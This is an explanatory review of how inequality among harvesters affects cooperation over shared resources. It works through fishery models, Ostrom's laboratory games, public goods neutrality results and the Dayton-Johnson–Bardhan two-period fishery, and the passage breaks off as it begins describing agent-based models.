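# Unequal harvesters of shared resources: what game theory, agent-based models and experiments show about cooperation

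## Shared resources and models with identical harvesters

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest, pasture, irrigation canal or groundwater basin, is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her studies of how people govern such resources, distinguished them from three other kinds of goods in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Private goods, such as food and clothing, are also used up, but sellers can keep people away from them. Public goods, such as weather forecasts and national defence, are also open to everyone, but one person's use leaves no less for others. Toll goods, such as theatres, differ in both respects, since they are easy to close off and one more visitor doesn't use up the show.

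Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, a review of the field's equations, trace the problem of overused shared resources to William Forster Lloyd's 1833 lectures about herdsmen on a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps everything it yields but bears only a small part of the overgrazing, because the rest falls on the other herds. If every herdsman acts on this reasoning, the pasture goes bare. Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, and he thought the people caught in it could not get out by themselves. Field researchers have since found many who did. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, surveys their work and describes groups all over the world that made their own rules and kept their resource going, as well as others that continued to ruin theirs.

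Whether a group succeeds in managing a shared resource may depend partly on its make-up. Villagers who are equals may find it easier to agree on a limit and trust one another to keep it. But a fisher who owns half the boats bears about half of the group's losses from overfishing, and may protect the stock for that reason alone. Both arguments are plausible and they point in opposite directions, so judging between them requires models and data.

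A harvester is anyone who takes from the resource. Cooperation means limiting one's harvest to the level that is best for the group, or obeying a rule that requires this. A defector harvests the amount that is best for themselves and ignores the harm to others.

### How harvesters differ

Heterogeneity is any difference among harvesters, while inequality covers only differences in wealth or endowment. An endowment is whatever a harvester starts with that limits how much they can take or give, such as money, land, boats, working hours, or tokens in an experiment.

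Wealth and harvesting capacity often go together, because a trawler costs more than a rowing boat, but a rich landowner may own no boat. Harvesters also differ in skill, so two fishers with the same boat can bring home very different catches. They differ too in their exit options, meaning the income they can earn away from the resource. Someone who could take a job in town can more easily fish less, but also loses less if the fishery collapses, so it is hard to predict whether a good exit option will lead a harvester to conserve more or less.

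Harvesters can also differ in position. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker (1990), in *The Nature of Common-Pool Resource Problems*, point out that farmers near the head of an irrigation canal may get much more water for their effort than farmers at the tail end, and that some fishing spots are far better than others. Finally, harvesters can differ in their beliefs about how much fish is left and what everyone else will do.

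Researchers mostly measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between two members of the group, taken over all ordered pairs and including each member paired with themselves, divided by twice the average holding. If four fishers own 1, 1, 2 and 6 boats, the average gap is 2 boats and the average holding is 2.5, so the coefficient is 2/5, or 0.4.

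Villages with the same Gini coefficient can differ in ways that matter for a shared resource. Four fishers with 0, 2, 3 and 5 boats also have a coefficient of 0.4, but one person owns most of the fleet in the first village, while in this one nobody owns more than half and one person has no boat. The coefficient also cannot reach 1 in a small group. If one of the four fishers owned all ten boats, it would be 0.75.

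### The fishery model

The oldest formal model of overuse, named after the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer, leaves out all of these differences. It is a representative-agent model, in which one average harvester, or one total amount of effort, represents everybody. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation reflects the fact that the sea's natural resources "yield no economic rent", meaning income above the cost of the effort spent.

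The biological half of the model is logistic growth. A stock of B tonnes of fish grows each year by rB(1 − B/K), where r is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock and K is the largest stock the sea can support. With r = 0.4 and K = 1000, a stock of 100 tonnes grows by 36 tonnes in a year and a stock of 500 grows by 100. A stock of 900 grows by only 36 because the fish crowd one another.

Harvesting takes away qEB, where E is fishing effort (boats, say) and q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. The whole system is then

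dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − qEB

and the stock stops changing when growth equals harvest, at B = K(1 − qE/r). With q = 0.01, each extra boat lowers the resting stock by 25 tonnes.

If a tonne of fish sells for 10 and a boat costs 20 a year to run, a boat that catches 1% of a stock of B tonnes each year makes a profit of 0.1B − 20. Boats are profitable when the stock is above 200 tonnes, so under open access (no limit on entry) more boats enter. Below 200 tonnes boats lose money and leave. Entry therefore stops when the stock reaches 200 tonnes.

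| | Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest profit | 16 | 600 | 96 | 960 | 320 | 640 |
| Largest catch | 20 | 500 | 100 | 1000 | 400 | 600 |
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

Open access puts twice as many boats on the water as the most profitable fleet and lands a third less fish. With sixteen boats, the most profitable number, each owner makes 40 a year. A seventeenth boat pushes the stock down to 575 and makes 37.5, so its owner gains by buying it. But the other sixteen owners now also make 37.5, a loss of 2.5 each, or 40 together, which is more than the newcomer gained. Each further boat, up to the thirty-second, also costs the other owners more than it earns, by a growing margin.

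Overfishing can also happen when a stock is not shared. Li and colleagues explain that a sole owner who discounts the future heavily will fish the stock down towards the open-access level, and may do best by catching and selling all the fish if money in the bank grows faster than the stock. A depleted stock alone is therefore weak evidence that cooperation failed.

### Eight identical harvesters

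The fishery model covers two cases, free entry and a single profit-maximising owner. Most real groups fall between these, with a limited number of people who each notice that their own harvest affects the yield. Game theory deals with such groups, and its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own.

Ostrom and two economists at Indiana University, Roy Gardner and James Walker, built the standard version for the laboratory. Eight players each get an endowment of e tokens per round, either 10 or 25. A token placed outside the resource pays a sure 5 cents, which plays the part of a wage. Tokens placed in the resource earn the group 23X − 0.25X² cents, where X is the total from all eight players, and each player receives a share of this in proportion to the tokens they put in. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating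 the Commons*, show that the payoff to a player who puts in x tokens simplifies. It is

5(e − x) + (x/X)(23X − 0.25X²) = 5e + 18x − 0.25xX

The first term is what the player would earn by staying out altogether. The rest is the surplus from harvesting.

A selfish player adds tokens until one more would no longer raise their own earnings. Another token earns 18 − 0.25X cents above the wage, but it also lowers the return on each of the player's own x tokens by a quarter of a cent. The player stops when 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0, or X + x = 72. Since all eight players are identical, X = 8x, so 9x = 72 and each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. Someone choosing for the whole group would count the loss on all X tokens and stop when 18 − 0.5X = 0, at a total of 36, or 4.5 tokens each.

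Each player earns a surplus of 16 cents a round at the equilibrium, about 40% of the 40.5 cents they would earn at the group optimum. With an endowment of 10 tokens, each player's total earnings are 66 cents a round at the equilibrium and about 91 cents at the optimum.

The endowment does not appear in the solution, so players with 25 tokens should choose 8, just like players with 10, as long as everyone has at least 8. Cases where some players have fewer require game theory with unequal players.

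The same algebra works for any number of players. With n identical harvesters, the equilibrium total is 72n/(n + 1), which is 36 for one harvester, 48 for two and 64 for eight. As n grows, the total approaches 72. At that total, a token in the resource earns 23 − 18 = 5 cents, the same as the wage. The surplus is then gone, as it is in Gordon's account of open access.

Group size has a milder effect in another design with identical players. The working paper *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons* contains a groundwater game in which each unit pumped makes water more expensive for everyone that round. In equilibrium, two players earn 94% of the best possible earnings and five players earn 79%. The paper also includes a two-player version in which the higher cost carries over into later rounds, as it does when a water table falls. Earnings are then highest if each player pumps 6 units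 in each of the ten rounds. In equilibrium, each player instead pumps about 34 units in the first round, 16 in the second and nothing by the seventh, trying to get the cheap water before the other does. This lowers earnings to 76% of the best possible. In the eight-player game, each round starts with a fresh resource, so it understates the problem wherever a stock can run down.

Groups of real players behave roughly as the theory predicts, but individual players do not. Ostrom reports that groups with 10 tokens earned on average 37% of the available maximum, close to the 40% of the equilibrium, while groups with 25 tokens earned −3%, slightly worse than if they had all stayed out. Hardly any players chose the predicted investment of 8 tokens. They invested more until the yield dropped sharply, cut back, and invested more again when it recovered. By the final rounds, total investment had come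 near the prediction. Falk and colleagues list totals of 60, 63 and 70 for the 10-token design and 63, 64 and 78 for the 25-token design.

### Playing again and again

In a single round, nobody has a reason to hold back. Neighbours who share a forest for decades can have one, because the others can retaliate later against anyone who defects. The textbook treatment uses four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to someone who defects while the others cooperate. R, the reward, is what each gets when all cooperate. P, the punishment, is what each gets when all defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to someone who cooperates while others defect. The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S.

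Suppose everyone cooperates until someone defects, and after that everyone defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the worth today of one unit of money due next round. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting once is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

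δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

S drops out because the condition concerns only the person thinking of defecting.

In the eight-player game, R is 40.5 cents and P is 16 cents, measured as surplus over the wage. If seven players each put in 4.5 tokens, an eighth with an endowment of 10 does best by putting in all 10, for a surplus of about 76 cents, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.59. With an endowment of 25, the eighth player would put in about 20 tokens and get 102.5 cents, and cooperation would require δ ≥ 0.72. A larger endowment for everybody therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, because defecting pays more, even though the equilibrium and the optimum stay the same.

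The laboratory results fit this only loosely, because the experiments had a limited number of rounds and grim trigger strictly requires that nobody can foresee the last one. When the Indiana team let players talk face to face before each round, groups with 10 tokens reached nearly 100% of the maximum and broke their agreements 5% of the time. Groups with 25 tokens reached 62% and broke them 13% of the time. Ostrom attributed the difference to the greater temptation.

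Grim trigger is a poor description of how people keep a commons going. Li and colleagues note that a poor catch caused by the weather can look like cheating, and one such mistake would end cooperation for good. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom says that her team coded dozens of fisheries and irrigation systems and found none where harvesters used grim trigger. The condition is better read as a statement about incentives, namely that cooperation is easier when harvesters value the future more and gain less by cheating.

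### What identical harvesters leave out

The fishery equations do not represent who harvests or who owns which boats. With free entry, the stock settles at 200 whether thirty-two boats belong to thirty-two families or to a handful of firms. If one owner controls all the boats, the stock settles at 600. The model cannot describe cases in between, such as a company with ten boats fishing alongside twenty families.

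The eight-player game represents individual harvesters but treats them as identical. Ostrom assumes that all players have the same endowment, face the same outside wage, hold the same position, and know all this about one another. These assumptions exclude almost every difference among harvesters that a visitor to a fishing village would notice.

Even when players have identical endowments and information, their beliefs about one another can still affect how they play. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, describes questionnaires in which players in a later run of the 25-token design explained their reasoning. The most basic rule was to put more into the resource whenever it had just paid better than the outside return. Some players did the reverse, cutting back after a good round because they expected the others to rush in.

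Models with identical harvesters also leave out differences in preferences, and averaging these can give a wrong answer. Falk and colleagues add to the game a dislike of earning more or less than the others. If all eight players feel this strongly enough, they can settle on a total harvest below 64. But a single purely selfish player rules out every such outcome in which all eight harvest the same amount. If a quarter of people are selfish, which the economists consider an optimistic guess, only about one group in ten has no such player. (Outcomes in which only some players restrain themselves can survive a few selfish players, but more than half the group must dislike being ahead quite strongly.) Replacing the eight with copies of their average gives every player some dislike of inequality, so restraint looks possible in every group when it is possible in few. Agent-based models, computer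 simulations of many individually specified harvesters, exist largely to avoid this kind of mistake.

### Taking and giving

Much of the evidence on inequality and cooperation comes from a related experiment, the public goods game, in which players give part of an endowment to a fund that benefits all of them. Usually, each token given pays every one of the n players an amount a, where a is below 1 but n times a is above 1. With four players and a = 0.5, each token returns half a token to the giver and two tokens to the group as a whole. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, although the group earns the most when everyone gives everything.

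Restraint in harvesting has much the same structure as contributing to a public good. A harvester who leaves a token's worth of fish in the water earns less, and everyone else earns more. In the eight-player game at equilibrium, a player who drops from 8 tokens to 7 loses a quarter of a cent, and the seven others gain 14 cents between them. Falk and colleagues treat the two games as very similar for this reason, and find that behaviour in both ends up close to the selfish prediction when players can't punish or talk to each other. Across twelve public goods studies with 1,042 participants, 73% gave nothing in the final round.

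The likeness has limits, though, because money in a public fund stays there, whereas fish left in the water are available to the next boat. In the eight-player game, a selfish harvester's best choice is 36 tokens minus half of what the others put in, so the selfish harvester takes one more token for every two the others hold back. In the standard public goods game, by contrast, a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others do. Players also seem to approach the equilibrium from opposite directions in the two games. Ostrom observes in a footnote to her Nobel lecture that people in public goods games start more cooperative than the equilibrium and drift down to it, while people in commons games start by doing worse than the equilibrium and slowly climb to it.

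Some shared resources involve both problems at once. Gardner and colleagues use the example of an irrigation canal, where digging out the silt is close to a public goods game because a farmer who doesn't help may still get water. The water itself is a common-pool resource, and a farmer who helps clear the silt can still take too much of it.

For the study of inequality, the most important difference between the two games is what the endowment lets a player do. In a public goods game, it limits how much a player can give. A player with 4 tokens can give at most 4, while one with 25 can provide much of the fund alone. In a harvesting game, it limits how much a player can take. A player with 4 tokens cannot reach the 4.5 that the group optimum allows each of eight players, and so cannot defect, while one with 25 can do a great deal of damage. Moving tokens from poor players to a rich one therefore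 concentrates the power to help the group in a public goods game, but the power to harm it in a harvesting game. Even if rich players give a smaller share of their endowment to a fund than poor players do, rich fishers will not necessarily overfish, so the two kinds of evidence have to be interpreted separately before anyone combines them.

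## Game theory when harvesters differ in wealth

The best-known argument that inequality helps a group comes from a 1965 book by the economist Mancur Olson on why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) uses the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports of their crop. A tariff would raise the price for all of them, including those who never paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues are very unlikely to determine whether the tariff is adopted, so a selfish farmer doesn't pay.

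Someone with a large enough stake may pay for a shared benefit even if nobody else does. Suppose a breakwater costs 100 and would be worth 150 to a fishing village, and each family benefits in proportion to the boats it owns. If ten families own equal numbers of boats, each gains 15, so none of them will build the breakwater alone. If one family owns 70% of the boats, it gains 105, so it is better off paying the whole cost than going without. The other nine families then get the shelter free, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

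Harvesting less resembles such a contribution, so the argument seems to apply to fishing, where whoever owns most of the boats will later catch most of the fish they spare.

### Transfers that change nothing

A small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good leaves the total contribution unchanged, which economists call neutrality. The economist Peter Warr proved a version of this in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Olson's argument, by contrast, implies that moving wealth towards the people with the most at stake should increase what a group provides for itself.

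For example, suppose two villagers each have 60 coins to divide between their own consumption and a shared fund. Each values the outcome at their own consumption multiplied by the size of the fund, so each does best by giving an amount that makes their consumption equal to the fund. In equilibrium, each keeps 40 coins and gives 20, so the fund holds 40.

If 15 coins move from one villager to the other, they have 45 and 75. The poorer one then gives 5 and the richer one gives 35, so both still consume 40 and the fund still holds 40. The consumption and fund total that each villager prefers depend only on the sum of their own money and the other's gift. The richer villager has 15 more coins but the other gives 15 less, so the sum and the preferred amounts stay the same. They also stay the same for the poorer villager, who has 15 fewer coins but receives 15 more through the fund.

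Olson's effect appears only when the poorer villager has fewer than 40 coins and so gives nothing. Neutrality then ends, and further transfers to the richer villager increase the fund. The fund grows to 50 coins when the villagers have 20 and 100, and to 60 when one of them has everything. At 60, the last coin in the fund is worth exactly one coin to the two of them together, so 60 is the efficient amount.

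Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review the theorem and its extensions in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, and describe a case in which a transfer can benefit even the people who lose money. Suppose only one of three people contributes to a shared fund. Taking a coin from each of the other two gives the contributor two more coins, and some of this money goes into the fund. If the increase in the fund is worth more than one coin to each of the people who paid, all three are better off. Neither would hand over a coin on their own, though, so the transfer needs an agreement or a tax.

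The theorem also assumes that people can turn their wealth into contributions one for one, which is realistic for money but not for land. A farmer who inherits a second field does not get more hours for clearing the canal. *Wealth inequality and collective action* (Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov, 2007) studies groups in which each member combines private land with a shared input such as water, and nobody can rent or buy land. If extra inputs bring diminishing returns, the group earns the most when all contributors have equal amounts of land, because a second field adds less to a large farm than to a small one. Perfect equality among all members is not always best, because concentrating land among fewer contributors gives each of them a greater interest in the shared input, as in Olson's effect.

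In the same paper, unequal landholding reduces the total amount a group takes from a commons, but it also distributes land inefficiently. A forest can therefore be in better condition while the villagers around it earn less.

### When the poor reach their limit

In the eight-player harvesting game, unequal endowments make no difference as long as everyone has at least the 8 tokens they want to put in. This is also a kind of neutrality, but a simpler one than Warr's because nobody changes their behaviour.

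Suppose eight players have 8 tokens each, and four of them each lose 4 tokens to the other four. The poor players now put in all 4 of their tokens and would put in more if they could. The rich players, with 12 each, still add tokens until X + x = 72, where X is the total the group puts in and x is the amount each rich player puts in. The poor supply 16 tokens and the rich 4x, so 16 + 5x = 72 and x = 11.2. The total put in falls from 64 to 60.8.

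The rich fill only part of the gap that the poor leave, because extra tokens lower the return on those a rich player already has in the resource. Four poor players together put in 16 fewer tokens, and four rich players together put in 12.8 more.

| How the 64 tokens are divided | Tokens in the resource | Group surplus (cents) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players with 8 | 64 | 128 | 40% |
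| Four with 4, four with 12 | 60.8 | 170 | 53% |
| Four with 0, four with 16 | 57.6 | 207 | 64% |
| Six with 0, two with 32 | 48 | 288 | 89% |
| Seven with 0, one with 64 | 36 | 324 | 100% |

Baland and Platteau (2001) prove the general result in *Economics of Common Property Management Regimes*, a handbook chapter on shared village resources. Transferring capacity from a harvester who uses all of it to one who has some to spare always reduces total effort. This raises the group's earnings because harvesters in this kind of game overuse the resource.

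The improvement leaves the poor players worse off. In the group where players hold either 4 or 12 tokens, each poor player's surplus falls from 16 cents to 11.2, while each rich player's rises to 31.4. In the last row of the table, seven players harvest nothing and the eighth does all the harvesting.

The result also requires the rich to have tokens left over. If four players hold 2 tokens each and four hold 6, everyone puts all their tokens into harvesting. Moving a token from a poor player to a rich one then shifts harvesting between them but leaves the total at 32 tokens.

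Wealth can also make harvesting cheaper, which may have a different effect. Farmers who pump groundwater often have to borrow money for their wells, and the rich usually borrow at lower interest. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, report a model by Aggarwal and Narayan in which efficiency first falls and then rises as farmers' borrowing costs become more unequal. Baland and Platteau warn against treating unequal costs as unequal wealth. A poor farmer who already borrows from a moneylender may pay the same interest after losing some land. The neighbour who gains the land can offer a bank more collateral and borrow more cheaply, so inequality then increases pumping.

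### The most tempted harvester

The table describes groups that play a single round and do not cooperate. When the game repeats, the grim-trigger condition for identical players, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), still applies, but T, R and P differ between harvesters with different endowments. Because a single defection ends the agreement, it lasts only if the condition holds for every harvester, including the one most tempted to defect.

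With 8 tokens each, R and P are still 40.5 and 16 cents but T is only 65, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.5. In the group where poor players have 4 tokens and rich players have 12, the best total is still 36, which they reach if the poor put in 4 each and the rich put in 5 each. The poor cannot cheat by putting in more because they have already used all their tokens. A rich player earns 45 cents by keeping the agreement, 87 by putting in all 12 tokens, and 31.4 in every round after the agreement collapses, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.75.

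The transfer that reduces overuse when players do not cooperate also makes cooperation harder to sustain. This is because the rich have more tokens to cheat with and lose less if the agreement collapses, since they do fairly well without one.

The group can reduce the temptation by letting the rich take more. If the poor put in 2.4 tokens each and the rich 6.6, the total is still 36, and δ needs to be only about 0.55. But the rich then take 73% of the harvest, and the poor must hold back even though they have the least. The group may therefore have to choose between an agreement that is fair by one standard but unstable and a stable one that seems unfair to the people who have to accept it.

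### A fishery with two periods

*Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons* (Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan, 1996) analyses a fishery in which two fishers share a stock of F tonnes for two periods. Unlike in the eight-player game, the resource grows, and whatever remains after the first period is multiplied by G before the second. The fishers own fishing capacities e₁ and e₂, and each unit of capacity can catch one tonne per period. If together they try to catch more than there is, they divide the stock in proportion to the capacity they use. Their combined capacity E is at least GF, so they could catch all the fish even after the stock has grown.

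Let F = 100, G = 4 and E = 400. If two fishers don't fish in the first period, they can catch 400 tonnes in the second. If they fish at full capacity in the first period, they catch 100 tonnes and nothing is left.

In the second period there is no future to save for, so both use all their capacity and each gets a share e/E of the catch. In the first period, a fisher who expects the other one to wait has to decide whether to take a tonne now. Left in the water, it becomes G tonnes, of which this fisher will get the share e/E. Waiting therefore pays if G × e/E is at least 1, or

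e ≥ E/G

which here is 100 units. The condition must hold for both fishers, since otherwise the one with too little capacity fishes early. This is also why the richer fisher's enthusiasm for conservation isn't enough. Adding to a stake that is already large enough does nothing, while taking from the smaller one can break the agreement.

When the poorer fisher holds less than 100 units, the outcome depends on how much they can deplete the stock. A fisher with 90 units takes 90 tonnes in the first period. If the richer fisher waits, the remaining 10 tonnes grow to 40, and the richer fisher gets 31. If the richer fisher also fishes early, they get 77.5 of the original 100 tonnes. So both fish early, and the total catch is 100 tonnes.

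A poorer fisher with 60 units leaves 40 tonnes, which grow to 160. The richer fisher's share of this is 136 tonnes, against 85 from fishing early, so the richer fisher does better by waiting, even though the poorer one cheats. Once the poorer fisher holds more than F(G − 1)/G, or 75 units, the richer fisher does better by fishing early. When the poorer fisher holds e units, with e below 75, the catch is e in the first period and 4(100 − e) in the second, for a total of 400 − 3e.

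| Poorer fisher's capacity | Gini coefficient | Catch in best equilibrium | Catch in worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 |
| 90 | 0.28 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 220 | 220 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 310 | 310 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 400 | 400 |

The third column shows the U-shaped relationship between inequality and conservation for which the model is known. Conservation succeeds when the fishers are fairly equal, collapses at medium inequality, and gradually recovers as the poorer fisher's capacity shrinks further. Olson's effect occurs on the right-hand side of the U, where one fisher owns so much that they conserve alone.

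Equality looks less favourable in the last column. Even when both fishers have 200 units, each would lose by waiting if the other is about to catch everything, so complete depletion in the first period is an equilibrium whenever full conservation is one. Equality makes conservation possible, but the fishers still have to trust each other to wait. Once the poorer fisher holds less than 75 units, the richer one conserves whatever the other does, and the outcome no longer depends on trust. If people usually end up in the depletion equilibrium when both exist, greater inequality never lowers the catch in this model, and past a certain point raises it.

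### More time and more fishers

With only two periods, nobody can punish a cheat, which, as Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan acknowledge, rules out most of the strategies neighbours might use to enforce cooperation. Suppose instead that the two fishers play the whole game repeatedly, starting each time with a new stock of 100 tonnes. A poorer fisher with 90 units of capacity gets 90 tonnes each time by waiting, 99 by cheating once, and 22.5 each time after cooperation has collapsed. Waiting is the better choice if the discount factor δ is at least 9/76.5, or about 0.12. For any capacity between 75 and 100 units, a δ of 0.25 is enough. The sharpest part of the collapse therefore disappears if the fishers care even moderately about the future.

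Repetition helps much less when the poorer fisher has fewer than 75 units. With 60 units, the poorer fisher gets 84 tonnes when the richer one conserves alone but only 60 when both conserve, so the prospect of the agreement ending gives the poorer fisher no reason to keep it. The richer fisher could threaten to fish everything out, which would leave the poorer one with 15 tonnes, but would lose 51 tonnes each time the threat was carried out.

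Larger groups make the original condition much stricter. Each of n fishers must hold at least E/G, so together they must hold at least nE/G, which cannot exceed E. Full conservation therefore requires G ≥ n, so two fishers need a stock that doubles between periods, while eight need one that grows eightfold. At the growth rate of 0.4 a year used earlier, a small, uncrowded stock takes nearly two years to double and more than five to grow eightfold, so people must wait a long time between periods. The model also ignores impatience, which has the same effect as a lower G. If poor fishers are more impatient because they need to eat this week, inequality does more harm than the table suggests.

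In groups with more than two fishers, partial conservation is the more likely outcome, with some waiting and others fishing early. Suppose two fishers hold 175 units each and five hold 10 each. The two large fishers wait, the five small ones take 50 tonnes in the first period, and the total catch is 250 tonnes. Moving one small fisher's 10 units to a large fisher raises the total to 280 tonnes. Moving 80 units from a large fisher to a small one instead leaves them with 95 and 90, both below the threshold of 100, and everyone fishes early for a total of 100 tonnes. A partial equalising reform can therefore lead to a smaller catch than no reform.

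The results also depend on the assumption that each additional boat adds the same catch until the fish run out, whereas in the fishery model with many boats each newcomer immediately lowers everybody's catch. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson concede that the first assumption is restrictive, and say that more general ones complicate the results considerably.

### Income from elsewhere

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan then give each fisher an exit option in the second period, such as a job in town. A fisher can now catch as much as possible early and leave. Waiting is better only if the fisher's share of the later catch is at least as large as the early catch plus the outside income.

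With the same numbers, a fisher who waits gets e tonnes, and one who defects gets up to 100 tonnes plus the exit income. If anyone can earn the equivalent of 50 tonnes in town, the threshold for waiting rises from 100 units to 150, and conservation is possible over a narrower range of inequality. If the exit income is 120 tonnes, the threshold is 220, so even two equal fishers with 200 units each will overfish and leave. Conservation is then an equilibrium only if one fisher owns everything.

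In this example, the poorer fisher defects first, because the wage in town is large compared with a small stake in the fishery. The same is true whenever the exit income is a concave function of wealth, meaning that it rises by less and less as wealth grows. (The result also assumes that someone with no wealth has no exit income.)

A convex function, under which exit income rises faster and faster with wealth, can reverse the pattern. Suppose a fisher with up to 200 units can earn nothing elsewhere, but each unit above 200 is worth 3 tonnes in another fishing ground, perhaps because only a large ship can make the trip. A fisher with more than 250 units does better by emptying the local waters and sailing away, while the poorer fisher, with 150 units or less, may still want to conserve. A sole owner with all 400 units would also leave, so the right-hand side of the U disappears. Dayton-Johnson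 and Bardhan prove that, with convex exit options, if conservation is an equilibrium for some division of wealth in which both fishers own something, it is also an equilibrium when they own equal amounts.

Baland and Platteau mention a forest in Uganda where poor charcoal-makers move from place to place and rich businessmen from the capital send trucks at night to cut timber. Neither group has much reason to care about the forest's future. Baland and Platteau add that outside income can also help conservation, because restoring a fishery or a pasture means harvesting less for years before seeing any benefit, and where people can't easily borrow, those with another income are better able to wait.

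### Rules that rich and poor will accept

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan then consider several rules that a community might adopt, starting with a transfer of capacity. If the poorer fisher holds 90 units and the richer 310, both overfish and catch 22.5 and 77.5 tonnes. If the richer fisher gives the poorer one 10 units, conservation becomes an equilibrium in which they catch 100 and 300 tonnes. The richer fisher then catches 222.5 tonnes more than before, provided that both settle on that equilibrium.

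The richer fisher has less reason to make such a gift as inequality grows. When the poorer one holds 20 units, the richer one already gets 304 tonnes by conserving alone, and giving away 80 units would reduce this to 300. In the model, therefore, the richer fisher makes the gift only when the poorer one could otherwise do serious damage.

A community could also confiscate whatever anyone catches in the first period. If it can do this to everyone, nobody fishes early. With 90 and 310 units and no exit options, conservation also becomes possible if only the richer fisher has the power to confiscate, because the poorer one then gains nothing from cheating and the richer one wants to wait anyway. Giving the power only to the poorer fisher achieves nothing, since that fisher is the one who wants to cheat.

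With convex exit options, the opposite can be true. For example, if two fishers have 120 and 280 units and the richer one can earn 240 elsewhere, fishing early and leaving is worth 340 tonnes to the richer fisher, while waiting is worth 280. If the poorer fisher can confiscate the early catch, leaving is worth only 240, so the richer one stays and waits.

Real communities often use simpler rules, such as the same quota for everyone. Suppose the poorer fisher holds 30 units. Without any rule, the richer one conserves alone and gets 259 tonnes, while the poorer one gets 51. An agreement to wait and split the catch equally would raise the total from 310 tonnes to 400, but the richer fisher would refuse because their share would fall to 200. A split of 320 and 80 would benefit both. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson explain that shrimp fishers in Texas faced a similar obstacle, because quotas tailored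 to each fisher were too hard to monitor and the most productive fishers stood to lose from uniform ones. Baland and Platteau (1998), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II*, argue more generally that inequality magnifies harvesters' gains and losses from imperfect rules, which makes it harder to find a rule that benefits everyone.

### Returns to effort

The first part of the same study, Baland and Platteau's *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons* (1997), concludes that inequality has an ambiguous effect when nobody regulates the resource. Their handbook chapter attributes much of this ambiguity to how individual efforts combine to produce a benefit.

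Inequality helps most when efforts add up and each further hour of work brings less benefit than the one before, as when families dredge a harbour channel. Each family works until the effort of another hour outweighs its share of the added benefit. The family with the largest share is willing to work longest, and by the time it stops, the channel is already deeper than the others would dig it. In equilibrium, this family does all the work. Increasing its share makes the channel deeper, while small transfers among the other families have no effect.

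The results differ when people either take part or stay away, as with a day's work on a canal. Suppose a day's work costs each worker 10, and ten families have equal shares in the benefits. If each worker adds 60 to the value of the canal, a family gains 6 from sending someone, so nobody comes. Concentrating the shares in five families raises the gain to 12, so those five each send a worker. But if each worker adds 120, all ten families send someone when their shares are equal, and only five do when the shares are concentrated. Whether inequality helps here depends on whether the resource is valuable enough for equal shareholders to work on it.

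Equality is best when every contribution is indispensable. A dyke that protects several farms works only as well as its weakest stretch, so its protection depends on the farmer with the least at stake. A rich neighbour's extra effort can't make up for a gap unless the neighbour is free to work on other people's land.

Projects that are worthless until complete, such as the breakwater, create a coordination problem. With ten equal families, nobody pays in one equilibrium, while in others the families share the cost and none pays more than 15. Olson's rich family removes the equilibrium in which nobody pays, because it will build alone. That equilibrium survives if the largest family is only moderately rich. With 30% of the boats, for example, it gains 45 from a breakwater that costs 100, so it won't build alone. In another equilibrium of this case, the nine small families, who together gain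 105, pay for everything.

Baland and Platteau observe that in the two-period fishery, the more fish one fisher leaves in the water, the more reason the other has to leave some too. In the eight-player game, a selfish harvester instead takes more when others hold back. This difference helps explain why unequal endowments steadily reduce overuse in that one-round game but can ruin conservation in the fishery. When one harvester's restraint encourages restraint in others, losing one cooperator can lead the rest to stop conserving, and a harvester too poor to gain from waiting may be the first to stop.

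## How agent-based models of harvesting work

The game theory so far has mostly dealt with small groups of people who can work out their best move. A real village may have fifty households with different land, habits and neighbours, sharing a stock that changes from year to year, and the equations for it are often too hard to solve. An agent-based model simulates the village instead. A researcher writes rules for how each simulated person, or agent, behaves, and a computer applies them year by year and records what happens to the stock and to cooperation.

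### One simulated year

In *Robustness of norm-driven cooperation in the commons to environmental variability*, Schlüter, Tavoni and Levin (2014) simulate harvesters who share a resource such as an aquifer. Their model adapts equations from *The survival of the conformist* (Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin, 2011) to simulate each person separately. Readers can work through a year by hand using the parameters published with those equations.

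Suppose 50 farmers share an aquifer that can hold 200 units of water and now holds 80. Thirty-five of them are cooperators, who each pump about 1% of the water a year, the amount that is best for the group. The other 15 are defectors, who each pump 2.5 times as much. During the year, rain and snowmelt add 50 units, 8 seep away and the farmers pump 56, which leaves 66 for the next year.

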